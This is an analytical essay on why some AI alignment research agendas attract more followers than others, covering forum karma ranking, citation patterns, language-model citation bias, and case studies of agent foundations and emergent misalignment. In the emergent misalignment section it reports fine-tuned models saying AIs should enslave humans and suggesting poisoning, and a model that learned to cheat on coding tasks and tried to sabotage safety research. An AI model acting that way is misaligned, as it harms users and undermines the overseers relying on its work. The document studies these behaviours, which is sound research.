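Researchers still have reasons not to spread themselves evenly over every agenda. Building on the most promising work helps a field abandon dead ends, and people who work on the same problem can share tools. Suppose there are 60 researchers and six agendas, and each agenda needs 20 researcher-years of work on software and datasets before the main research can start. This preparation would take two years with ten people on each agenda, but only four months if all 60 chose the same one.

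A larger group can also check its own work more thoroughly. If only three people understand a method and they all wrote the paper, nobody else can easily spot a mistake. If 60 people understand it, several can repeat the experiment, and a student who wants to learn it can choose between supervisors. In the drug simulations, larger groups almost always found the better option because they had more data between them.

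Whether concentration is worthwhile depends on how much it improves an agenda's chances. Suppose 60 researchers on one agenda have a 30% chance of solving the problem, and each of six groups of ten has a chance *p*. If the groups succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, splitting up is better when

1 − (1 − p)⁶ > 0.3

This is true if *p* is more than about 6%, so a small group needs only about a fifth of the large group's chance of success to justify splitting up. But if ten people are too few to make any real progress, their chance could easily be lower than that. Splitting up would also help less if the groups all failed for the same reason, such as misunderstanding how future systems will behave.

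Shared tools also make it harder to leave a popular agenda. A researcher may think a rival agenda has better ideas and still sensibly stay with the popular one because it has working software, experienced colleagues and jobs. An agenda that became popular partly by luck can therefore keep its lead even if nobody overestimates it. If many of its researchers would prefer the rival but none wants to move alone, they would switch only as a group.

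## Where do alignment researchers find ideas, and what does each channel favour?

Alignment researchers find ideas through several channels. Suppose a researcher thinks of a better way to run debates between AI systems. The researcher may first post the idea on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, which automatically copies the post to LessWrong, a larger site run by the same team that covers reasoning and AI. A preprint on arXiv may follow, and a conference paper some months later. If a popular account such as AK's shares the preprint on X, many machine learning researchers will see it that day. If the researcher works for an AI company, the company may also present the work on its research page. A mentor in a training programme may also give the idea to a newcomer as a project.

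arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't rank them by merit, so readers have to do most of the sorting. That job is getting harder. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier and roughly 1,800 per working day. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, a measure that its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap in response to AI.

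Language models probably account for some of the growth. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. After an author's first such abstract, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences), relative to the output of similar authors who showed no signs of using AI. These figures may be too high, because authors in a productive period are more likely to post a paper that reveals their use of AI.

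The same study suggests that good prose has become a less useful guide to what is worth reading. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. This prediction fits the evidence that people give more weight to status when they are unsure how good the work is.

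### How LessWrong ranks posts

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and the total is the post's karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the list of latest posts uses the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site. Hacker News describes its basic method as dividing a post's points by a power of its age:

score = K / Tᵍ

Here K is the post's karma, T is the number of hours since it appeared, and g determines how quickly posts sink. If g is 1.5, a post needs eight times as much karma at 24 hours as it had at 6 hours to keep the same score, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. Few posts can keep gaining karma that fast for long, so the people who see a post in its first hours strongly influence how many others ever see it.

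Neither Hacker News nor LessWrong ranks posts by their authors' karma, but LessWrong gives users with more karma stronger votes. According to a list by LessWrong developer jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, which is worth between 1 and 16 points.

The table shows how one strong vote would affect a 12-hour-old post with 20 karma, again assuming g is 1.5. The last column shows how long the post's score would take to fall back to its previous level if nobody else voted.

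| Voter's karma | Points added | Post's new karma | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6 | 26 | 2.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 9 | 29 | 3.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 13 | 33 | 4.8 hours |
| 500,000 | 16 | 36 | 5.8 hours |

Only the last two users could lift the first post above a rival post of the same age with 30 karma by casting a single strong vote.

LessWrong gives users with more karma stronger votes so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new arrivals. Vote strength rises slowly with karma, so a user with 100 times as much karma as another may have a strong vote only about twice as large. But users earn karma from everything they write, so prolific or popular writers have more influence over what becomes popular.

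Unequal weights also make a vote total less reliable unless the heavier voters are better judges. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, a group of voters with weights *w* is only as reliable as this number of equally weighted ones:

(Σw)² / Σw²

With one 13-point vote and thirteen 1-point votes, the effective number of voters is 26² / 182, or about 3.7, instead of 14. A weight of 13 to 1 would be ideal only if each newcomer's errors had 13 times the variance of the experienced user's.

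Users disagree about whether weighted voting works well. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one user objected that a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Another replied that weighted votes help make moderation sustainable, and that most of the posts they had seen voted below zero deserved it. Both drew on their own experience and offered no data.

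### What moderators and software add

LessWrong's moderators also affect what people see. By default, the list of latest posts includes only "Frontpage" posts, which must be broadly relevant to the site, of lasting interest and written to explain rather than persuade. Moderators also feature about three posts a week as "Curated" and send them out by email. In January 2025 this email had more than 30,000 subscribers and typically over half opened it, so a few moderators can put a post in front of some 15,000 people even if it received only moderate karma.

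The site's default settings also give extra karma in the rankings to posts about rationality and how the world works. The team introduced this boost when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else, according to LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. An alignment post without a boosted tag therefore needs more votes to reach the same position. But readers can change these settings, and those who mainly want alignment posts can use the Alignment Forum.

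The same announcement describes a front page for logged-in users that takes half its posts from the latest list and half from a recommendation system. In an early randomised test, people who received recommendations clicked on 20–30% more of the posts they saw. After looking at the recommended posts, the developers judged that the system had achieved this with clickbait. They required half of its recommendations to be more than a year old and another 30% to be at least a month old, although this reduced clicks. Votes were little help in screening out the clickbait, because readers seemed to vote on it at least as much as on other posts.

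Recommending older posts gives overlooked work a second chance, which a list based on recent votes cannot do. However, a system that learns from clicks and votes has more information about posts that were already popular.

A list of posts shows readers only the title, karma and author unless they open a post or its preview, as LessWrong noted when it introduced a newer feed. Readers therefore learn who wrote a post and how others voted before they read the argument. LessWrong displays names by default, and in peer review, Vernon Smith's name attracted more reviewers and made them more favourable.

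### Does karma overrate posts that everyone can judge?

The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and includes many people who work on AI safety. *Karma Police*, a post there, argues that the forum's ranking rewards consensus too much and value too little. Most voters aren't experts on any given topic, so the most upvoted posts tend to be ones a typical member can understand, on subjects such as spending or the community itself. A detailed criticism that is hard to check may be more valuable but get fewer votes.

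The effect can be large even if specialists vote more readily. Suppose 1,000 people see two posts. Everyone feels able to judge the first, and 10% upvote it. Only 100 people can follow the second, and 30% of those upvote it. If all votes count equally, the first post gets 100 points and the second gets 30. The first post then stays near the top for longer, so the gap grows.

According to the EA Forum's staff, all ten of the forum's highest-karma posts in 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Voting on an alignment forum would similarly favour a readable essay about AI timelines over a proof in agent foundations. Authors may also write more of whatever did well last time.

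One defence of karma is that it measures interest, not quality, and that readers need a measure of interest. If the top posts were excellent but too technical for most people, high karma would no longer help them find something to read. This is a good reason for a general audience to use karma as a reading guide, but not for a funder or newcomer to treat it as a sign of which agenda is most promising.

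Others reply that high-karma posts are usually good, and that the real problem is good posts with low karma. *Karma Police* includes a rough test based on the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which users scored older posts from −9 to +9. It compares the review's top 150 posts with the 371 posts that had the most karma after adjusting for the forum's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, but more than half of the 150 posts weren't among the 371.

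The correlation depends on the author's arbitrary choice to give every missing post a rank of 1,000. The Decade Review also isn't an independent check on karma, because many of the same people voted in both, and they were more likely to have read posts that karma had made visible. Shared tastes and exposure would both make karma look more accurate than it is.

The test is more informative about overlooked posts than overrated ones. It started with posts that people valued in hindsight and found that many had not stood out by karma, which supports the second reply's view that low karma is weak evidence against a post. To find out whether high karma is strong evidence in a post's favour, we would need to start with high-karma posts and count those that people later considered unimportant. LessWrong's annual Review, in which users reassess older posts, could provide the data.

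The EA Forum now gives community posts less prominence, and its post *follow and filter topics and an update to the community* explains how readers can change that weighting. *Karma Police* calls this a good move but complains that it encourages authors to avoid the community label. The weighting also can't separate posts within a topic, because an accessible post about alignment and a highly technical one have the same label, and reducing the weight of one would reduce the weight of both.

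### Are company papers more influential or just more visible?

AI papers by company researchers tend to be cited more than papers by academics. For *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project at the University of Hong Kong, Chow and Poon examined 399,881 AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, using a database snapshot from May 2026. They measured each paper's citations over five years and how far it redirected later research.

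For the second measure they used a disruption index. The usual form is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the earlier work, D is 20/100, or 0.2. A positive value suggests that researchers now treat the new paper as a starting point, while a negative value suggests that they see it as an addition to existing work.

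The table shows the estimated chance that a paper was in the top tenth of its year on each measure, after statistical adjustment.

| Authors | Top tenth for citations | Top tenth for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Academic and company | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Company only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Company papers were about twice as likely as academic ones to be among the most cited, but somewhat less likely to be among the most disruptive. This is weak evidence that companies get attention out of proportion to their influence, because the disruption index doesn't capture some kinds of influence. For example, a paper that makes an existing method practical could change what thousands of people work on while they continue to cite the original method. The index also depends on complete reference lists. A paper will look highly disruptive if the database is missing its references,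 because later papers can't appear to cite them.

An earlier study, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), found the opposite pattern for disruption. Articles from company teams were more disruptive than those from academic teams, which tended to consolidate earlier work. But it also found that company papers were cited more. Among AI papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be highly cited by 2020. The evidence that company papers get more citations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they redirect research less.

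*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that papers written jointly by companies and universities averaged over 50% more citations than company papers and three times as many as university papers. In the 2024 study, however, this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for team size and field.

This evidence doesn't show how much of the companies' advantage comes from visibility. Companies can hire successful researchers and pay for large experiments, which may make their papers better. They are also well known, and reviewers at WSDM who could see authors' names seemed to favour papers from top companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular. If they mainly cite one another, their higher citation counts could partly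 reflect how many such papers there are.

These studies cover AI research as a whole, so the company advantage could be larger or smaller for alignment papers. A company's safety team may have access to models that outsiders can't study, which is a good reason to cite its work. But the company also decides which results to publish and present on its website, and it has little commercial reason to promote an agenda that doesn't apply to its own systems.

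### Mentors and their projects

In training programmes such as MATS, newcomers work with an experienced alignment researcher, who often proposes the project or has to approve it. Few people hear about an agenda this way, but those who do spend several months on it instead of a few minutes.

Suppose a programme has 20 mentors, 12 of whom work on interpretability, and each mentor has three places. Interpretability will then get 36 of the 60 participants, even if the applicants would have spread evenly over six agendas. An agenda whose few researchers are too busy to supervise anyone will get none. If some participants later become mentors, one year's distribution will also influence the distribution a few years later, much as in the urn model.

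This is inferred from how the programmes work, not measured. The programmes could also favour small agendas, since organisers can deliberately recruit mentors from them. One enthusiastic mentor with places for three participants might do more for an agenda with five researchers than a widely read post would. Mentors also know their subjects well enough to explain an idea that would get few votes on a forum.

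### Do language models recommend what is already famous?

Researchers can also ask a language model what to read or cite. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of this. The researchers gave GPT-4 the opening parts of 166 machine learning papers with the references hidden and asked it to fill them in from memory. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' real references. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

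Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, extended the test to 10,000 papers from many fields. They asked GPT-4o for 274,951 references and matched about 43% of them to real publications. Around 90% of those matches were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

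A model is more likely to reproduce a famous paper's details correctly, so excluding invented references could itself bias the results towards famous work. To check, the researchers compared the real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of that paper's most cited references. The model's suggestions still had more citations. In any case, only the real suggestions matter for visibility, because a reader can't follow up an invented reference.

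Newer models also tend to favour highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models in four fields and found that the real papers the models cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields overall. That comparison exaggerates the bias, because human authors also cite well-known papers more than typical ones.

Liu and colleagues used a fairer baseline, comparing the papers models cited with those humans had cited for the same kind of statement. They took 1,746 language-processing papers whose citations they had labelled, removed individual sentences containing citations, and had six models write replacements. The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers humans had chosen. When the sentence contrasted the new work with the cited one, the gap was much smaller, and two models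 chose less-cited papers than humans did.

The models also wrote fewer contrasting citations than the human authors did (11–17% of the total, compared with 19%). They replaced 13–31% of the original contrasting sentences with supportive ones. Giving GPT-5.1 access to live web search made almost no difference. If researchers accept such suggestions, an agenda's critics could become harder to find even if its citation count keeps rising.

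The models were less biased than people in another respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7–10% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the models. An author with no connections in a field might therefore have a better chance of being cited by a language model than by the field's established researchers, but only if the model has information about their work.

### The same favourites, even without citation counts

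AI models might concentrate their citations on certain papers even when they can't see which ones are famous. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the publication years and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short articles. For each article, the model was given 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

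The 12 papers that each model cited most received 23–30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Each model also ignored between 2 and 20 of the papers completely, although it saw each one about 30 times. This is very unlikely to be chance. A model choosing ten papers out of 30 at random would pass over a given paper with probability ⅔, so the probability of passing over it 30 times in a row is

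(⅔)³⁰ ≈ 1 in 190,000

Models from different companies mostly favoured the same papers. Even the best mixture of the eleven models left 55% of the excess concentration, so asking several chatbots for references is a poor substitute for independent opinions. When the models could cite papers without a limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and the favouritism disappeared, so it mattered because of the limit of ten.

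Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks. Their 12 most popular papers received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance in this smaller set. However, one person completed most of the tasks, and experts who chose carelessly would produce the same result. The models may also have recognised some papers from their titles and abstracts and remembered which were well known. The experiment therefore shows that the models share strong preferences, but not whether fame is the reason for them.

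### What happens when researchers use these tools?

The main evidence against a bias towards famous papers comes from people's actual behaviour. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers around February 2023, when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine. They compared visitors from Bing with those from Google, before and after the change. Bing users began to open books 26% more often, and the papers they opened had fewer citations than before and a median age 0.18 years lower.

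Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing changed their citations in the same direction. Compared with other authors, they became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average 0.38 years more recent and had about 2% fewer citations.

These results conflict with the laboratory tests less than they seem to. Bing's chatbot searched the web, whereas the two earliest tests made models answer from memory. Real users can also ignore suggestions they already know about or ask for less obvious ones. Authors who use a language model to polish an abstract may not have used it to find references, so their citations may be weak evidence of what it recommends.

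The comparison of Bing and Google is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on detecting AI-assisted writing. But the people who switched to Bing when the chatbot arrived may have had different interests from those who already used it, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Their data also end in June 2024, before AI systems that run long literature searches on their own became common.

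How a researcher uses a chatbot may matter as much as which model it runs on. Someone who asks for the most important papers on AI alignment will probably get a list of famous ones, because that is close to what they asked for. They have a better chance of finding an obscure paper if they describe a specific technical problem and have the system search for earlier attempts to solve it, provided the paper's author used similar words for the problem.

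## Do the most visible alignment agendas gain the most followers?

Visibility is clearly not enough by itself to gain an alignment agenda many followers. Agent foundations had famous advocates for years and still has only a handful of full-time researchers. Emergent misalignment began as an accidental finding by a small group, yet it attracted follow-up work from a university and a leading AI company within about four months. It is much harder to tell how much visibility contributes, because the two agendas differ in many other ways.

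### Counting papers and people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most detailed comparison. It sorts a year of papers and forum posts into about 70 agendas and estimates how many people work full-time on many of them.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Listed outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, mostly with sparse autoencoders | 44 | 50–100 |
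| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithms a model's components carry out | 33 | 100–200 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study why training on one narrow bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general | 17 | 10–50 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical and philosophical theories of agents | 10 | none given |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge | 6 | none given |
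| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 4 | 2–20 |

An agenda with fewer outputs than another can have more staff. Reverse engineering has fewer outputs than sparse coding but about twice the estimated staff. The mismatch between outputs and staff is larger for iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's behaviour through training. Arb Research lists 18 outputs in the two entries with that name but estimates that more than 500 people work in the area, mostly at AI companies.

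The counts also depend on how Arb Research draws the boundaries between agendas. It splits interpretability into 14 entries with a total of 202 listings, though some papers appear more than once. Agent foundations and the related tiling agents agenda (the study of whether a system that modifies itself can keep its goals) together have 14 listings. The gap between interpretability and this kind of theory is therefore much larger than 44 to 10.

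### How reliable is the list?

Arb Research calls the review shallow because its team were not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The team collected over 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, and went through the results by hand. They also asked 10 friends in the field to review a draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

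The search made visible work easier to find. It covered all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and links collected by four commentators. A paper by someone less well known usually had to include "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract to be found. The resulting list could therefore show a correlation between visibility and output even if visibility had no effect on what people work on.

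Arb Research also acknowledges that its count mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that researchers can already write papers about. A theorist who spends the year on an idea without publishing adds nothing to the count. It therefore probably understates the size of agent foundations, although it's hard to say by how much.

At least one entry contained serious mistakes. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment projects, reported that the titles of all three outputs in its entry were invented, although the links led to real work. A critique listed in the same entry didn't seem to exist. Arb Research has since corrected the entry, which still lists three outputs. But a manual check had missed these errors, so there may be others.

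The staff estimates are even rougher. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), the previous edition, estimated that Alex Altair's agent foundations group had 1 to 10 people. Altair replied that the average for the year was 2.

Differences between the review's editions don't reliably show which agendas are growing. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to 800 in 2025, while Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. Growth alone would have produced about 360 links, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. The boundaries between agendas also changed. The review's *Methodology* page describes the new ones as "less charisma-based" and more about the type of solution.

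### Agent foundations had fame but few followers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed the agent foundations agenda and promoted it for years, but few academics took it up. The agenda had a dedicated online forum, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the most widely read writers on AI risk.

Organisations classed as agent foundations had 8 full-time staff, compared with 122 at those classed as interpretability, according to the list behind the 2025 estimate of around 600 technical AI safety workers. These figures are approximate because the list gives each organisation only one category. Agent foundations also depends on very few people for its published output. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten outputs that Arb Research lists.

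This is evidence against the simplest visibility explanation, that a famous advocate is enough to attract followers. But the agenda was mainly visible to people who read forums about AI risk. A mathematician or computer scientist with the right skills might never have come across it, or might have seen it only as a series of blog posts unrelated to their field.

MIRI's prominence had attracted followers to agent foundations, but it may later have helped drive them away. The institute became extremely pessimistic about solving alignment, and by 2024 it had moved from technical research to advocacy. People who associated agent foundations with MIRI may have concluded that the whole approach had failed.

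We also can't know how many followers these agendas would have had without their famous advocates. Agent foundations offers few jobs and slow results, and without Yudkowsky's readers it might have had no followers. Visibility may therefore have increased its following, though not enough to overcome these disadvantages.

### How emergent misalignment spread

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a small non-profit, were studying whether language models can describe their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the examples didn't mention. The resulting model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so they asked it about unrelated subjects. It sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans or suggested poisoning a husband.

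After extra training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without that training, it almost never did. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described the team's controls in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk at a workshop in spring 2025. He reported essentially no misalignment when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code and given a reason for it.

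The finding suited social media because it was surprising, slightly frightening and easy to explain with one example. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others, notes that experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result. Evans guessed that many people at the workshop had first seen the original paper on Twitter. It came from a small team, but Evans had worked at Oxford and was already known in the field.

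The team also made it easy for others to join in. In early March 2025, soon after the paper appeared, Betley and Daniel Tan posted *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up projects. They wrote that many people had expressed interest, and they invited anyone considering a project to contact them. In the comments, a reader pointed prospective contributors to a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Arb Research estimates that the agenda has since received over $1 million.

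In June, researchers at Imperial College London reported that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations had the same effect as training on insecure code. Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. An OpenAI study published the same month suggested that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model had already learned, and found that further training could reverse the effect. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that the original paper appeared at ICML 2025.

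Much of the publicity came too late to explain this early follow-up. Quanta Magazine's article appeared in August 2025. The Australian Science Media Centre later issued *AIs behaving badly* (Mew), a release with experts' reactions, and Qureshi (2026) interviewed Evans for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Posts on Twitter came early enough to matter, but nobody seems to have measured how many follow-up researchers found the paper through them.

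### A cheap experiment with an uncertain measurement

Replicating the finding doesn't require a large company's resources. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a test on an open model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained only a small add-on to the model, for 500 steps per dataset, and released their code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open models. Researchers have even produced it with the smallest possible add-on of this type.

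The early results on open models were weak, however. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* noted that the original team had found misalignment rates of only 4–5% in one open model, and that the follow-up's replication reached 6%. The commenter also objected that the most striking results came from hand-picked questions or from prompts that resembled the training data. Turner and colleagues then built datasets that produced a much stronger effect. Early followers therefore made the agenda more convenient, and later researchers could start from better models than Betley's team had.

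Emergent misalignment is still difficult to measure. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether each answer is misaligned, and the result can depend on the judge's instructions. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports a small audit and concludes that the current tests are good for discovering the effect but not yet reproducible enough. The paper doesn't dispute that the effect exists, which would be hard to do given the replications across several model families.

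Research on the agenda has also continued past the initial excitement. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans described an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used the model to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined why the effect varies so much between questions. They found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This work suggests that the agenda offers more than a memorable headline, but it could also continue because it now has funding, tools and trained people.

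### Rival explanations

Emergent misalignment had good publicity, but it also had almost every other advantage an agenda could have. The table lists five factors other than visibility that could explain why an agenda gains followers, and what we would expect to see if each were important.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Follow-up rises after exposure, even if nothing else changes |
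| Quick experiments | Agendas with short, cheap projects produce more papers per person |
| Open models and code | Follow-up rises when someone releases a usable model or tool |
| Fit with conference review | Reviewers accept the agenda's papers more often than equally careful papers on other agendas |
| Jobs at AI companies | Headcount follows hiring and falls when a company closes a team |
| Judgements about importance | People work on the problems they consider most important, even at some cost to their careers |

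Agent foundations does worse than emergent misalignment on nearly all of these, so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the two. Other agendas are more informative because they have only some of the advantages.

Weak-to-strong generalisation was highly visible but seems to have gained few followers. OpenAI introduced it in late 2023 with a widely discussed paper and released code, and other researchers could run similar experiments on small models. If visibility, speed and open code were enough, it should have had many followers by 2025, but Arb Research lists only four outputs. OpenAI had broken up the team behind the agenda in 2024, so the low number best fits the explanation that adoption depends on jobs. However, the count may be too low, because some related papers appear under other entries and the list may omit academics who work on the technique without mentioning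 AI safety.

Quick experiments seem to have a clearer effect on how many papers an agenda produces than on how many people work on it. Sparse coding has 0.44 to 0.88 listed outputs per person. Data filtering, which removes harmful material before a model's main training, has 4 outputs and an estimated 10 to 50 staff, or 0.08 to 0.4 outputs per person. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on an existing model, but they often have to train a new model from scratch to test data filtering properly. Company researchers may also publish less of their work on data filtering, which would widen the gap.

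Importance is harder to assess because researchers disagree about it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) takes 13 core problems from a list by the researcher known as davidad and counts the agendas that could help with each. It lists 29 agendas for the problem of goals that generalise wrongly in new situations, only 6 for corrigibility (keeping a system willing to accept correction or shutdown), and none for the problem that a plan for preventing catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. The counts are one team's best guesses, and they don't show how many researchers work on each problem.

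Even so, Arb Research matches both agent foundations and emergent misalignment to the problem of wrongly generalised goals, so the difference in their popularity is unlikely to come only from which problems people consider important. Researchers could still have good reasons to prefer one approach over the other, such as a belief that theory won't apply to real neural networks.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the conference explanation holds for alignment research. To do so, we would need to know which papers conferences rejected and which were never submitted.

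### Do researchers cluster where results come easily?

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks most of the field works on easy problems rather than the ones that matter most. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Part of Wentworth's explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two newcomers, one working on how to find out what a model really knows and the other on debate. The first comes to understand why the problem is hard, makes no progress and leaves. The second gets modest results and keeps receiving funding. He also thinks people instinctively avoid a problem when they can't see where to start, and then rationalize avoiding it.

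The first mechanism could be powerful even if newcomers had no preference. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 30% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one get a result they can show to a funder, and everyone else leaves. After three years, the numbers remaining are

50 × 0.3³ ≈ 1.4 and 50 × 0.8³ ≈ 25.6

About 95% of the remaining researchers would work on the easy problem, even though everyone knew about both problems and visibility played no part. Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

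His example doesn't fit the 2025 list well, though. If debate produced results easily and this were enough to keep people working on it, we would expect more than six outputs. Debate may be harder than he suggests, or steady results may not be enough to keep people working on it.

Others argue that it is sensible for researchers to choose problems they can make progress on. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others support. Instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model, they apply simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems and test experimentally whether the tools help. Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, has argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

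Theorists also disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, who helped develop debate, published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Someone who commits to one theorist's view of the central problem could spend a decade on the wrong question, with no experiment to reveal the mistake.

The disagreement between Wentworth and his critics depends on whether progress on current models will carry over to much more capable ones. If it will, easy problems are a good place to start, because each result makes the next problem more manageable. Otherwise, the field could publish hundreds of papers without reducing the risk. The number of followers an agenda has doesn't show which side is right, since both would expect tractable agendas to be popular.

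Each researcher may also have good reason to choose a tractable problem, but their combined choices may not distribute effort well across the field. A newcomer who needs a paper to get a job has a strong incentive to join a productive agenda, even if it already has a hundred researchers and one more would add little.

### What data would separate the explanations?

The number of followers an agenda gains from a group of newcomers is

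followers = N × a × c

where N is the number of newcomers, *a* is the share who have heard of the agenda and *c* is the share of those who choose it. Suppose agent foundations gains 6 followers from 1,000 newcomers. If 60% had heard of it and 1% of those chose it, telling everyone about it would raise the number only to 10. If just 12% had heard of it and 5% of those chose it, telling everyone could raise the number to 50. In the first case the agenda mainly has a problem with its appeal, and in the second with its exposure.

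A survey of applicants to training programmes could measure both shares for every major agenda. In one application round at MATS, personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X and an introductory course. These figures don't show which agendas applicants knew about or why they rejected some of them. The estimate of 50 could also be too high, because people already interested in theory are more likely to have heard of agent foundations. Describing randomly chosen agendas to applicants would avoid this problem.

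Dates would help test the other explanations. Researchers could record when each agenda received major publicity, when someone released useful code and when companies opened or closed teams, then check which events came before a rise or fall in follow-up work. They could start with Arb Research's published data, which includes 3,300 candidate links, but a fair study would also need to search for work by people outside the original list of about 120 researchers.

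A survey could measure how much an agenda's perceived importance affects researchers' choices by asking which agenda they would choose if every option offered the same salary, job security and chance of publication. If most would stay where they are, they probably believe in their agendas. If many would move to the same neglected agenda, that would suggest it is small more because of career incentives than because it lacks merit.

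## Did sparse autoencoders spread further than their results justified?

It is usually hard to say whether an alignment agenda is more popular than it deserves, because nobody has measured how good it is. Sparse autoencoders are a partial exception. They became one of the most popular tools in interpretability during 2024, and in 2025 several teams compared them with much simpler methods, which usually did better.

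### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by using a different combination of numbers for each concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to find these combinations, which researchers call features. It converts the activations, x, into a longer list of coefficients, c, one for each feature. It then adds the features together in those amounts to get a reconstruction, x̂. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs to minimise

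L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

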